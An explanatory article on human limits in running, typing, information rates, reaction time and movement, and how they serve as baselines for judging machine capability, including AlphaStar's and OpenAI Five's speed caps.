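# Human cognitive and physical limits as reference points for judging machine capability

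## What counts as a human limit

A human limit is a level of performance that people do not exceed under stated conditions. Examples include the fastest people can run or type, the least practice they need to learn a language, and the longest they can watch a screen before they begin to miss things. Psychologists, physiologists and engineers have measured such limits for more than a century. People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) now use these measurements as reference points, because a machine's test score means little without a familiar comparison such as human performance.

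*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a conceptual paper, objects to treating human-like intelligence as the "golden standard" for AI, since human intelligence is only one of many possible forms and has its own constraints. Even a reader who agrees needs to know what those constraints are, which is difficult because people use the word "limit" for several quite different numbers, including some that half the population exceeds.

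### Typical values, records and bounds

The marathon is a convenient example because many people run it, officials time them all, and physiologists have tried to calculate how fast a person could possibly run 42.195 km.

A typical value is the mean or median for some group. *The New York City Marathon* (Knechtle, Thuany and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 publications on the race, gives a mean finishing time of about 4 hours 40 minutes for recent editions. In the first edition, in 1970, the 55 finishers took an estimated 3 hours to 3 hours 10 minutes. The typical value rose by about an hour and a half because the group changed, not because runners got worse. The 1970 finishers were all competitive runners, whereas most of the 53,639 people who completed the race in 2019 ran for recreation. Elite runners got faster over the same period.

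Running with Rock's blog post *What Was the Average Marathon Time in 2024?* reports a median of 4:25:33 for about 400,000 finishers of American marathons. It calls that number meaningless because the median is 4:14 for men and 4:41 for women, and age shifts both. "Meaningless" seems too strong. The figure describes those finishers well, but we can learn little from it about any other group, and nothing about the many people who have never tried to run a marathon.

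A record is the best that anyone has done so far. The men's marathon record is 1:59:30, which Sabastian Sawe of Kenya ran in London on April 26, 2026. World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirmed it that July. Sawe took 65 seconds off the previous record. He and Yomif Kejelcha, who finished 11 seconds behind him, were the first men to break two hours in a record-eligible marathon.

Records are also a poor guide to the performances below them. The New York course record fell 15% in its first five years and only another 5% over the next forty. But *On the records* (2017) compared the top 100 finishers year by year and found that elite times improved rapidly and bunched together in the early 1980s, then spread out again in later years.

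A bound is a claim about what biology or physics allows, and somebody has to calculate it. The best-known attempt for the marathon is by the physiologist Michael Joyner. Joyner (1991), in *Modeling*, multiplied three quantities:

- maximal oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a runner's body can use, in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute
- the lactate threshold, here the fraction of that maximum that a runner can sustain for two or three hours
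- running economy, the speed that a runner gets from a given amount of oxygen

Joyner then gave an imaginary runner the high values that researchers had found among elite athletes. With an uptake of 84 and a threshold of 85%, the runner could use 71.4 ml of oxygen per kilogram per minute for the whole race. At the running economy of the two most efficient runners in an earlier study, that rate corresponds to 23.6 km/h on a treadmill. Joyner reduced this speed by about 10%, mostly for air resistance and partly because oxygen use rises over two hours of running. The result was 21.46 km/h, or a marathon in 1:57:58, when the world record was 2:06:50.

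Joyner acknowledged that this estimate could be wrong in several ways. If each of the three exceptional values occurs in one person in a thousand, and they are independent, one person in a billion has all three. It may also be impossible for one person to have all three. The running economy figures came from speeds of up to 17.7 km/h, and Joyner extended the line well past them. Without the 10% correction, the estimated time drops to 1:47:13, which he considered unrealistic. He also mentioned anecdotal reports of runners who could sustain 90% of their maximum, and with 90% in place of 85% his equations give about 1:52. In Sports Illustrated's *What it will take to run a sub-two-hour marathon* (2016), Joyner described the paper as more a thought exercise than a prediction.

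Still, the estimate has held up well. The record has fallen by more than seven minutes since 1991 and is now 92 seconds slower than the calculated time. Physiologists still use the framework, which *35 Years of Joyner’s Endurance Performance Model* describes as a classic. If somebody runs faster than 1:57:58, the estimate will have been wrong, since no runner can exceed human biology. The true limit remains unknown, as is usually the case with limits.

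A record also doesn't show how far away the bound is. In *The biological limits to running speed are imposed from the ground up*, Weyand, Sandell and colleagues (2010) had people run forwards and backwards at top speed. They concluded that the minimum time a foot needs on the ground to apply the necessary force limits sprinting speed, rather than the maximum force of the legs. A news release from SMU, Weyand's university, suggested on this basis that people might reach 35 or even 40 miles per hour, compared with the nearly 28 that Usain Bolt reached. That would put the bound at least a quarter above the record, whereas the gap in marathon speed is a little over 1%, though the sprint figure is much more speculative.

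Typing gives a second set of numbers, closer to the mental skills that matter for AI. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, tested 168,960 volunteers online. The mean speed was 51.56 words per minute, the fastest tenth typed above about 78, and the fastest typists reached 120 or more. The volunteers were mostly young people who had come to a typing website to test themselves, so their mean is not the average for the public. The paper also mentions a "lower bound" of about 60 milliseconds between keypresses. This is the quickest value in the data, not a limit derived from the properties of nerves or fingers, so it belongs with the records.

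### Rates, experience and endurance

Limits also differ in what they measure. Some are rates, such as metres, keystrokes or decisions per second. Others are amounts of experience, such as the number of words a child hears before speaking in sentences, or the number of attempts a player needs to master a game. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little experience. Endurance limits measure how long a person can sustain a given level of performance.

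Rate and endurance are separate limits in running. *Outrun*, a newsletter essay (LaSarre, 2026), calculates that Bolt averaged 23.35 miles per hour when he ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds. Sawe averaged one mile every 4 minutes 33 seconds, or about 13 miles per hour, for two hours. Both men hold running records, but neither record could be worked out from the other. Even a rate needs a stated period, because the 28 miles per hour that people quote for Bolt is his top speed, while the 23.35 average includes his start.

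The typing study shows how a test can measure one of these quantities and miss the others. Each volunteer copied 15 short sentences, with breaks allowed between them, and made about 810 keypresses, which takes little more than three minutes at the average pace. The result is a rate, and it doesn't show how the same people would type in the sixth hour of a working day or how many hours of practice had brought them to 50 words per minute. Dhakal and colleagues asked whether people had taken a typing course, and those who had were only about 5 words per minute faster, but whether someone has taken a course is a poor measure of experience.

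Speed, learning and stamina need to be judged separately because a machine can exceed human limits in one and not in another. A system could work very fast and still need far more examples than a person to learn the job. Another could learn from few examples but deteriorate over a long task. A claim that machines have escaped "human limits" therefore needs to specify which limits.

### Measuring information in bits

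Running can be measured in metres and typing in keystrokes, but comparing typing with reading, or a person with a machine, requires a unit that does not depend on the activity. Researchers usually use the bit, from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

The game of twenty questions shows how bits add up. One player thinks of a thing and the other asks yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question splits the remaining possibilities in half, so each answer is worth one bit. One answer distinguishes 2 things, two distinguish 4, three distinguish 8, and twenty distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. In general, picking one out of *N* equally likely possibilities takes a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of *N*. Doubling the number of bits squares the number of possibilities,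 so forty questions would cover about a trillion things.

"Equally likely" is an essential part of the definition. If the first question is "Is it the Eiffel Tower?" and the tower is one of a million equally likely things, the answer will almost certainly be no, so the question yields about 0.00002 of a bit on average. A letter of English carries so little information for the same reason, since a reader can often guess the rest of a sentence from its first half. Shannon estimated that ordinary text averages about one bit per character.

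Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, convert typing speed into an information rate, the number of bits per second that a person takes in or expresses in behaviour. An advanced typist types 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second. At 5 characters per word and 1 bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. They apply the same measure to memorising a shuffled deck of cards. The 52 cards can lie in about 2^226 orders, so memorising one order means taking in about 226 bits. The record holder in 2018 looked at the cards for 12.74 seconds, which gives about 18 bits per second.

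Both examples come from the top of the distribution. The average volunteer in the typing study, at 51.56 words per minute, would produce about 4.3 bits per second by the same arithmetic. The difference hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, who want to explain why behaviour is about a hundred million times slower than the flow of data from the senses, because a factor of two is negligible in a gap of that size. It would matter a lot to somebody asking whether a particular machine types faster than people do.

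### Three uses of a limit in judging machines

Human limits are most familiar as scores for machines to beat. Researchers give people a test, record the result as a human baseline (the measured performance of a described group), and see whether the machine does better. The baseline can be a typical value or a record, as long as the group is described and the test is fair to both people and machines, though a fair test is hard to design.

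A human limit can also serve as the unit for measuring a machine's ability, as horsepower did for steam engines. Some researchers describe AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Zheng and Meister recommend bits per second partly because the measure applies to both brains and machines, though they add that it is just one framework for describing human experience. A human unit must stay constant, and typical values may not. The average finishing time in the New York marathon, for example, has grown by half since 1970.

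The last use of a human limit is as a premise in a forecast. The argument is roughly that people are slow, learn a limited amount in a lifetime and get tired because of their brains and bodies, and that machines, which have neither, will therefore go far beyond people. A typical value or a record cannot support this argument, because people may yet improve on both. The argument needs a bound and the cause of that bound, since only the cause shows whether machines are exempt. In Joyner's calculation, oxygen uptake limits only the runner, but air resistance, for which Joyner slowed his ideal runner by 7 or 8%, would also slow a motorcycle. Lacking a human body therefore removes only some of the constraints on people, and a forecaster has to work out how much remains separately for each limit.

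### What "superhuman" has to specify

A pocket calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any living person, so it is fair to call it superhuman at multiplication. This misleads nobody, because everyone knows what a calculator does and that it will never decide which numbers are worth multiplying. Without "at multiplication", the claim is either false or meaningless. Readers can infer the missing words when the machine is a calculator, but not when it performs hundreds of different tasks.

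Anyone comparing a machine with humans needs to name the reference group as well as the task. A robot that ran a marathon in three hours would beat the average New York finisher of recent years by an hour and forty minutes, roughly match the field of 1970, and finish an hour behind Sawe. Whether it is superhuman depends on which of these runners it is compared with. "Superhuman" is useful only as shorthand for "better than this group of people at this task". "Human-level" has the same weakness, and forecasters define it in several incompatible ways.

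Even the name of a task can be too vague for a fair comparison. The New York marathon course climbs about 247 metres in total, which Knechtle and colleagues say makes a men's world record there highly unlikely. If the robot ran its three hours on a flat indoor track, it would be a mistake to compare its time with a New York finisher's, even though both would be marathon times.

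## How fast people take in and send out information

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimate that people take in information and express it in behaviour at about 10 bits per second. According to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, they reviewed existing studies on subjects including typing, games, memory contests and reaction times, and ran no new experiments.

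Ten bits per second is far below the speed of any computer. Whether it is fair to compare the two depends on what the human rate counts, and that rate leaves out a good deal.

### What the rate counts

The calculation starts from an observer's uncertainty. Anyone can predict the next second of a sleeping person's behaviour, so that behaviour carries almost no information. The next second of a typist's behaviour is harder to predict. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

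H(A) = −Σ p(aᵢ) log₂ p(aᵢ)

A is the set of possible actions, and p(aᵢ) is the probability of action aᵢ. For *N* equally likely actions, the formula reduces to log₂ *N*.

Entropy alone won't do, because it grows with the precision of the measurement. A hand movement has far more possible versions if the observer records it in microns than in centimetres. Zheng and Meister solve this by giving the person a task. Hitting a different key changes a typist's text, while holding a key down for 92 milliseconds instead of 91 does not, so they count keys and ignore milliseconds. They then subtract the variation that has nothing to do with the task:

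I = H(A) − H(A|C)

C is the context, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty about A that remains once the observer knows C. A manuscript determines every keystroke of a perfect copyist, so H(A|C) is zero and all of H(A) counts toward the rate. Typing errors raise H(A|C) and lower the rate.

Most of the disagreement about human information rates comes from estimating H(A). English is highly predictable, so each character carries much less than the 4.75 bits it would carry if the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely. In 1951 Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter, and from their success he estimated that a character of English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. For a typist making 10 keystrokes a second, that range gives 6 to 13 bits per second, compared with 47.5 if all characters were equally likely. Zheng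 and Meister use a round figure of one bit per character and arrive at 10 bits per second. Typists do seem to depend on the predictability of English, since they slow down sharply when copying random characters, which they should type about as fast if finger speed were the only limit.

### Rates across different activities

The same method gives these rates for other activities, all from Zheng and Meister's survey:

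| Activity | Calculation | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits (record) | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing the right response to a light | information in the choice ÷ reaction time | about 5 |
| Copy-typing English (advanced typist) | 10 characters/s × 1 bit | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (record) | 65 bits in 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Listening to a presentation in English | 160 words/min × 5 characters × 1 bit | 13 |
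| Memorising a deck of cards (record) | 226 bits in 12.74 s | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 7–9 letters per glance of 0.2–0.25 s × 1 bit | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | syllables/s × bits per syllable | 39 |
| Recognising drawings | about 2 objects × 10 bits in 0.5 s | 30–50 |

The cube is the most useful of these because it separates perception from movement. Tommy Cherry, an American teenager, studied a scrambled cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it, taking 12.78 seconds in total. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits while studying it. He spent a similar amount of time studying the cube and turning it, which suggests that slow hands were not the main obstacle. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck,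 since perception runs at about the same rate as action.

Several entries deserve less trust. Viewers saw the drawings for half a second but surely kept working out what they had seen after that, so nobody could sustain 40 bits per second. The range for reading is equivalent to 336 to 540 words per minute, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a typical speed for non-fiction of 238 words per minute, or about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also list expert Tetris play at about 7 bits per second, but the assumptions they give (36 possible placements for a T-shaped piece, three or four pieces a second) produce a rate between 16 and 21.

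The table also mixes typical values with records, and the typical values for speech and reading are higher than the records for memory. "Ten bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister say their estimates are probably reliable to within a factor of 2.

### The gap between the senses and behaviour

The estimate for the senses starts from a single cone, a cell in the eye that detects colour and detail. Its voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, and can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives log₂(100²) × 20, or roughly 270 bits per second. An eye has about 6 million cones, so together they take in 1.6 billion bits per second, or 10⁸ times the rate of behaviour. Meister calls this ratio the largest unexplained number in brain science.

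The ratio depends on where the input is measured. About a million nerve fibres leave the eye. At 50 impulses a second and 2 bits per impulse, they could carry at most 100 million bits per second, so the retina has already discarded over nine tenths of the data. This figure, like the one for the cones, is the most that the cells could transmit under ideal conditions, whereas the 10 bits per second describes what people actually do. Xie and Alanwar report a lower estimate for the nerve fibres of about 10 million bits per second, which researchers scaled up from recordings of guinea pig retinas. That estimate would reduce the ratio from a hundred million to a million, which would need explaining just as much.

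No explanation for this discrepancy is generally accepted. People seem to make decisions one at a time. Chess grandmasters, for example, examine one line of play after another, and guests at a party follow a single conversation. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would be smaller "if we could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel". Psychologists often attribute the restriction to limited neural resources, but Zheng and Meister found no convincing account of which resource is scarce. A realistic simulation of a simple decision needs only about 2,000 neurons, and the prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, has about a billion.

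The figure of 10 bits per second summarizes good human performances, and nobody has derived it as an upper limit from the properties of neurons. A forecaster can't yet say what causes the limit, or whether the same cause would also limit a machine doing similar work.

### Why speech comes to 13 or 39 bits per second

The table gives two rates for spoken language that differ by a factor of three. The lower rate, for a listener, combines Shannon's figure of one bit per character with a pace of 160 words per minute, which is recommended for instructional talks. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) got the higher rate by multiplying two separate measurements.

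They first recorded people reading texts aloud in 17 languages and divided the number of syllables by the duration. The slowest speaker produced 4.3 syllables per second and the fastest 9.1. Then they turned to large collections of written text and calculated how much information an average syllable carries, given the syllable before it in the same word:

H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

X is a syllable and Y is the next one. If one syllable always follows another, the second carries no information, because a listener could predict it from the first. The formula averages the remaining uncertainty over all pairs, giving more weight to common syllables.

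Information per syllable ranged from about 5 bits in Basque to 8 in Vietnamese. CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from the French research agency, compares this to guessing among 32 syllables or among 256. Languages with less information per syllable tend to be spoken faster, so their information rates cluster around 39 bits per second. To reach that rate, a speaker needs almost 8 syllables a second at 5 bits per syllable, but only about 5 at 8 bits.

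The finding that languages trade density against speed doesn't depend much on the absolute number, but the number depends heavily on how much context the calculation includes. Shannon's guessers could use the whole sentence so far, grammar and common sense. Coupé and colleagues counted only the preceding syllable as context, and only within the same word, so words that any listener could have guessed still count as new information. An English syllable has three or four characters, so by Shannon's estimate it would carry only three or four bits. This difference in context accounts for about half of the discrepancy, and the rest arises because the speakers read faster than a careful lecturer talks.

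Zheng and Meister point out that Coupé and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the true rate is below 39 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar note that the figure also leaves out tone of voice, emotion and the speaker's identity, which would add to the total. For the words alone, 13 bits per second is closer to what an attentive listener learns, while 39 is closer to what someone would have to transmit if the listener could use almost no context.

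### Objections to the 10-bit figure

The most serious objection is that Zheng and Meister left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including these signals would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found Zheng and Meister's argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski developed the criticism in a published comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). According to Xie and Alanwar, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that most neurons in the brain and spinal cord help control movement, and that most of the information a person handles passes through this unconscious control.

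Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that the body's posture conveys about 465 bits per second. It counts 14 major joint groups, allows each of them 10 positions and samples them 10 times a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). Like counting the keys on a keyboard to measure the information in typing, this wrongly treats each position as independent of the others. The position of a knee is a good predictor of the ankle's position, and an even better predictor of where the knee will be a tenth of a second later. The true figure for posture must therefore be lower, though the calculation doesn't show by how much.

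Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, defends leaving the details of movement out of the measure of how fast people send out information. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times a second. Each turn also requires placing the fingers, adjusting the grip and correcting by touch, but the measure doesn't count these separately because they all serve that one decision.

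Ignoring small differences in movement works for Rubik's cubes and typewriters, where they leave the result unchanged. It works less well for walking, where a late ankle correction can cause a fall. If the task is to cross a rocky field, that correction ought to count under Zheng and Meister's own definition. They give no rate for walking. Their closest calculation is for a tethered fly, whose attempts to turn with its surroundings carried 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in its visual system conveys about the same kind of motion. But this covers only one direction of steering in an insect that could not move freely. The figure of 10 bits per second therefore describes deliberate choices and is of little use for comparing a human body with a robot's.

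Others object that people learn a great deal from their senses without noticing. Zheng and Meister reply with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes and their visual cortex partly rewired itself to suit. Edges in a normal environment occur at all angles across 180 degrees, while the kittens saw a range of about 40, so even a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is convincing for edges, but people might still absorb much more about faces, voices or familiar streets. Zheng and Meister accept that this is conceptually possible, although they know of no convincing proposal for how it would work.

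Zheng and Meister describe the feeling of seeing a whole scene in rich detail as an illusion. Sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point where a person is looking, but since people can look anywhere, everything seems sharp. As a test, they suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the room. They also consider an artist who draws entire cities from memory after a helicopter flight. If he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air, he would have absorbed 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. These examples show how little people retain and can report, but measuring behaviour can't show whether the experience itself contains more.

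### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and converts it into text, speech or cursor movement. Elon Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow to keep up with thought, which he calls a "bandwidth problem". Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it used, so they suggest he use a telephone instead.

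Measured rates for brain implants are still below that of a good typist. An implant that decodes imagined handwriting reached 90 characters per minute in 2021, or 1.5 bits per second at one bit per character. By 2023 another implant was decoding attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute. That is about 5 bits per second, half the typist's rate, before any deduction for wrongly decoded words. Devices that need no surgery are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second for a commercial interface, against roughly 5 to 6 for a mouse. These figures come from a pointing test, which calculates information from the size and distance of targets, so they are not directly comparable with rates for text.

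For a person who cannot speak or move, 5 bits per second is an enormous gain. The case for an implant is weaker for someone with a working voice, but it remains open. Jiang points out that every rate in Zheng and Meister's survey comes from people using ordinary bodies, and it is not yet known whether people form plans or meanings faster than their bodies can express them. The cube and memory contests are evidence against a faster inner rate, since they involve little movement during the phase being measured and the rates are still near 10 bits per second.

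Jiang also describes a limit that would remain even if implants could read such a stream. More electrodes would pick up words that a person is silently reading, considering or deliberately suppressing, as well as those they mean to say. The user has to decide which of these to send. Software can help by predicting the intended words and offering fewer choices, as it already does on phones. But adding electrodes doesn't shorten the time a person needs to recognise and approve a message.

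### The output of a language model

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words averaging about four characters in English. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens per second, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. At one bit per character, its output is 400 bits per second, the same as 40 advanced typists combined.

This comparison is fair only if the model is doing the same kind of task as the typists. A manuscript determines what a copyist should type, but a chatbot can answer a question in many ways, and models usually choose each token partly at random from the likely candidates. If the same prompt produces a different essay on the second attempt, some of the variation is noise, which is part of H(A|C) and must be subtracted from the total. The model's rate would be nearly the full 400 bits per second on a copying task but lower on an open question, and nobody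 can say how much lower without specifying which differences between two essays matter.

The model's speed is also of limited use to a human reader, who at 238 words per minute needs 20 seconds to read what the model writes in one second. Machines that talk to each other aren't limited by human reading speed. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two AI voice agents began a call in English, then switched to modem-like sounds after each had confirmed that the other was an AI. A model can also run as thousands of copies at once, which gets around the human limit of one train of thought that Meister finds so puzzling.

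### Sharing knowledge by copying weights

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has argued that the largest difference in communication between people and digital systems is that digital systems can share what they know vastly faster. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. Two copies of a network can learn from different data and then exchange or average their weights so that each acquires what the other learned, whereas people have to put their knowledge into sentences.

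A trillion weights of 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A person reciting them at 10 bits per second would need 1.6 × 10¹² seconds, or about 50,000 years. A home internet connection running at 100 million bits per second could transfer them in 44 hours.

But the two figures measure different things. The 10 bits per second counts only the information left after removing everything predictable or irrelevant to the task, while 1.6 × 10¹³ bits is the size of a file of model weights. Engineers can often store the same weights with 8 or even 4 bits each and lose little performance, so a large part of the file is not knowledge in any useful sense.

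Zheng and Meister's estimates for the brain show how much the time needed to pass on its information depends on whether one counts storage or experience. They count about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons at 5 bits each, which gives 5 × 10¹⁴ bits of storage. A person dictating at 10 bits per second would need about 1.6 million years to pass that on. Zheng and Meister also estimate that a person absorbing 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years could learn 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes, which would take 100 years to pass on at the same rate. The 50,000 years for a model is based on storage.

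A small example makes the comparison fairer. Suppose one of two identical models trains on a 1,000-word article, and the other needs to catch up. Copying the weights means transferring 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. But the article contains only about 5,000 bits, at one bit per character, and the second model could reach the same weights by training on it in exactly the same way. The copied weights therefore contain no more than about 5,000 bits of information that is new to the second model. A person could read the article in a little over four minutes, though they would not remember all of it.

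In this case, copying saves the work of learning but hardly any communication. The saving is large when the material is a whole library instead of one article. A thousand copies of a model can each study a different part and then pool the results, whereas a thousand people who divide up a library still have to teach each other what they read. Copying also transfers skills that nobody can put into words. Hinton is right that machines have an advantage here that people lack entirely, but the 50,000-year figure doesn't measure it.

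Human messages also convey more than their bit count suggests. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a codebook that speaker and listener already share. The word "car" takes only a few bits to send, but it brings to mind what the listener knows about cars. Copying all of a model's weights sends the codebook along with the message, so its bit count isn't directly comparable to that of a sentence.

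Hinton emphasises that networks can share weights only if they match. A weight's role depends on all the other weights, so the corresponding weight in a separately trained network may have an unrelated function. Averaging two such networks usually produces one that works worse than either. Even initially identical copies can become too different to combine well if they train separately for long. Models with different designs have to learn from each other's outputs, as people do, although a model's output can include the probability of every possible next token instead of only the selected token.

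Two people's brains never match in the way needed to transfer a skill by copying a pattern of activity from one cortex to another. In Jiang's example of a pianist, the pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and previous experience, all of which differ from the pianist's. A faster connection between the two brains would not remove these differences.

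## Reaction time and speed of movement

Typists read ahead, so a rate of 10 bits per second doesn't show how long any single response takes. Psychologists call the interval between a signal and the response to it reaction time. It matters more than the rate when a driver has to brake for a child in the road.

### Simple and choice reactions

A simple reaction test has one signal and one response, such as pressing a key whenever a light comes on. Francis Galton measured visual reaction times below 190 milliseconds in young people in the 19th century, according to *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015). Recent large studies have found longer times, which also differ markedly between laboratories. Woods and colleagues attribute part of this to delays in the computers that run the tests. A quoted "human reaction time" may therefore include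 delays from the screen and mouse.

In a choice reaction test, a person must pick the response that matches each of several signals. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) describes a test in which people pressed one mouse button for a target letter and the other for any different letter.

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick found that choice reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices:

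T = b log₂(n + 1)

Here *n* is the number of equally likely signals and *b* is the time per bit. The 1 is added to account for the possibility of no signal, as *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains. Zheng and Meister's figure of about 5 bits per second for this kind of task means *b* is about 0.2 seconds. The formula then gives 0.2 seconds for one signal, 0.4 for three and 0.6 for seven.

Ray Hyman extended Hick's law to signals with unequal probabilities, which is why psychologists call it the Hick-Hyman law. People respond faster on average when they can guess what is coming. If one of two signals appears nine times in ten, each signal carries 0.47 bits on average instead of 1, and the average response is about a tenth of a second faster.

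The 0.2 seconds per bit is typical, not a limit. Long practice reduces it, and so does an obvious match between signal and response. For example, if the signal is a buzz under the finger that has to press, extra choices add almost no time.

The logarithmic relationship between reaction time and the number of choices may not be unique to people. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) describes a neural network that recognises handwritten digits and takes longer when there are more digits to choose from, along a roughly logarithmic curve like the one in Hick's data. The network's units imitate randomly firing neurons, so this is weak evidence about machines in general, but it suggests that part of the slowing comes from the difficulty of telling more alternatives apart. The network's response time in seconds also depends on how fast the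 hardware runs each step.

### Nerves, decisions and muscles

A simple reaction of 220 milliseconds can be divided into parts. Their approximate durations come from physiology and vary with the brightness of the signal and the type of key.

| Stage | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| The eye responds and its signal reaches the visual cortex | 50 |
| The brain detects the signal and releases the response | 110 |
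| The command travels from the motor cortex to the hand | 20 |
| The muscles build up force and move the key | 40 |

Chemical and electrical processing in the retina takes up most of the first 50 milliseconds of a reaction to a visual signal. Nerve conduction takes only about 25 or 30 milliseconds of the whole reaction, so replacing nerves with wires would save little time. When a person must choose among seven signals, nearly all of the additional 0.4 seconds is spent deciding.

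Researchers can separate some of these stages by subtraction. *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury* used a finger-tapping test to estimate how long each person took to initiate a movement, then subtracted that from the person's reaction time. The remainder is the time needed to detect the signal.

Comparing hand and foot responses is another way to estimate how much the nerves contribute to reaction time. *Neural Bases of Age-Related Sensorimotor Slowing in the Upper and Lower Limbs* reports that 24 younger adults took 222 milliseconds to respond by hand and 257 by foot. The longer path to the foot probably accounts for less than half of the 35-millisecond gap. Among 24 older adults, the gap was 19 milliseconds (255 by hand, 274 by foot), although their nerves were no shorter. The first measured response of the visual cortex was equally fast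 in both groups, and age mostly affected later stages of processing.

### Moving to a target

Once a person has decided, the hand or foot still has to get somewhere. Paul Fitts found in 1954 that the time this takes rises with the logarithm of the distance to the target divided by the target's width. A common form of Fitts's law is:

T = a + b log₂(D/W + 1)

*D* is the distance, *W* is the width, and *a* is a small fixed time. With a computer mouse, people manage about 5 bits per second, so *b* is again about 0.2 seconds per bit. A button 20 mm wide and 300 mm away is a 4-bit target (300/20 + 1 = 16, or 2⁴), and reaching it takes about 0.8 seconds plus *a*. Doubling the button's width saves a little under 0.2 seconds.

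The two laws describe delays in nearly every human action. People take longer to choose when they have more options, and longer to reach targets that are smaller or farther away. Software that sends commands directly to a program has no hand to move, which became a problem when researchers wanted to test whether AI systems could outplay people at fast video games.

### Slowing game-playing systems to human speed

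StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build economies and armies in real time. Professionals make several hundred actions per minute. The game's designers allowed for the limits of human hands and reactions, and removing those limits "changes the nature of the game", according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's system AlphaStar. DeepMind therefore restricted AlphaStar's speed.

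In matches that DeepMind presented in January 2019, an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either opponent, and took about 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind had capped it at 600 actions per minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a full minute.

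Many players still thought the matches unfair. A cap of 600 actions per minute, measured over 5 seconds, allows 50 actions, and AlphaStar could make most of them in a single second of fighting, when they mattered most. Human totals also include many redundant clicks, so equal counts don't mean equal numbers of useful actions. The early system could view all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera to see them. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, told players that even with a camera, AlphaStar received a list of what it had built.

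AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* largely accepts that AlphaStar won because it was faster and more accurate than any human. But it adds that action counts alone are not enough to compare AlphaStar with human players, because mouse accuracy, camera control and the difference between combat and other actions also matter.

Later that year, DeepMind introduced a version that had to use a camera and had stricter limits on how often it could act, which the company set with Wünsch (DeepMind, 2019). The new cap was 22 actions in any 5 seconds, though one of these could count as up to three on the game's own counter. This version played all three of the game's races and reached Grandmaster, the top league. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI* put it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, or roughly the top 135, but not good enough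 to beat the very best.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute over OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2. In 2018 the system reacted in about 80 milliseconds, which OpenAI raised to 200 after complaints. When it beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares this with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, since reliable figures for Dota professionals are hard to find.

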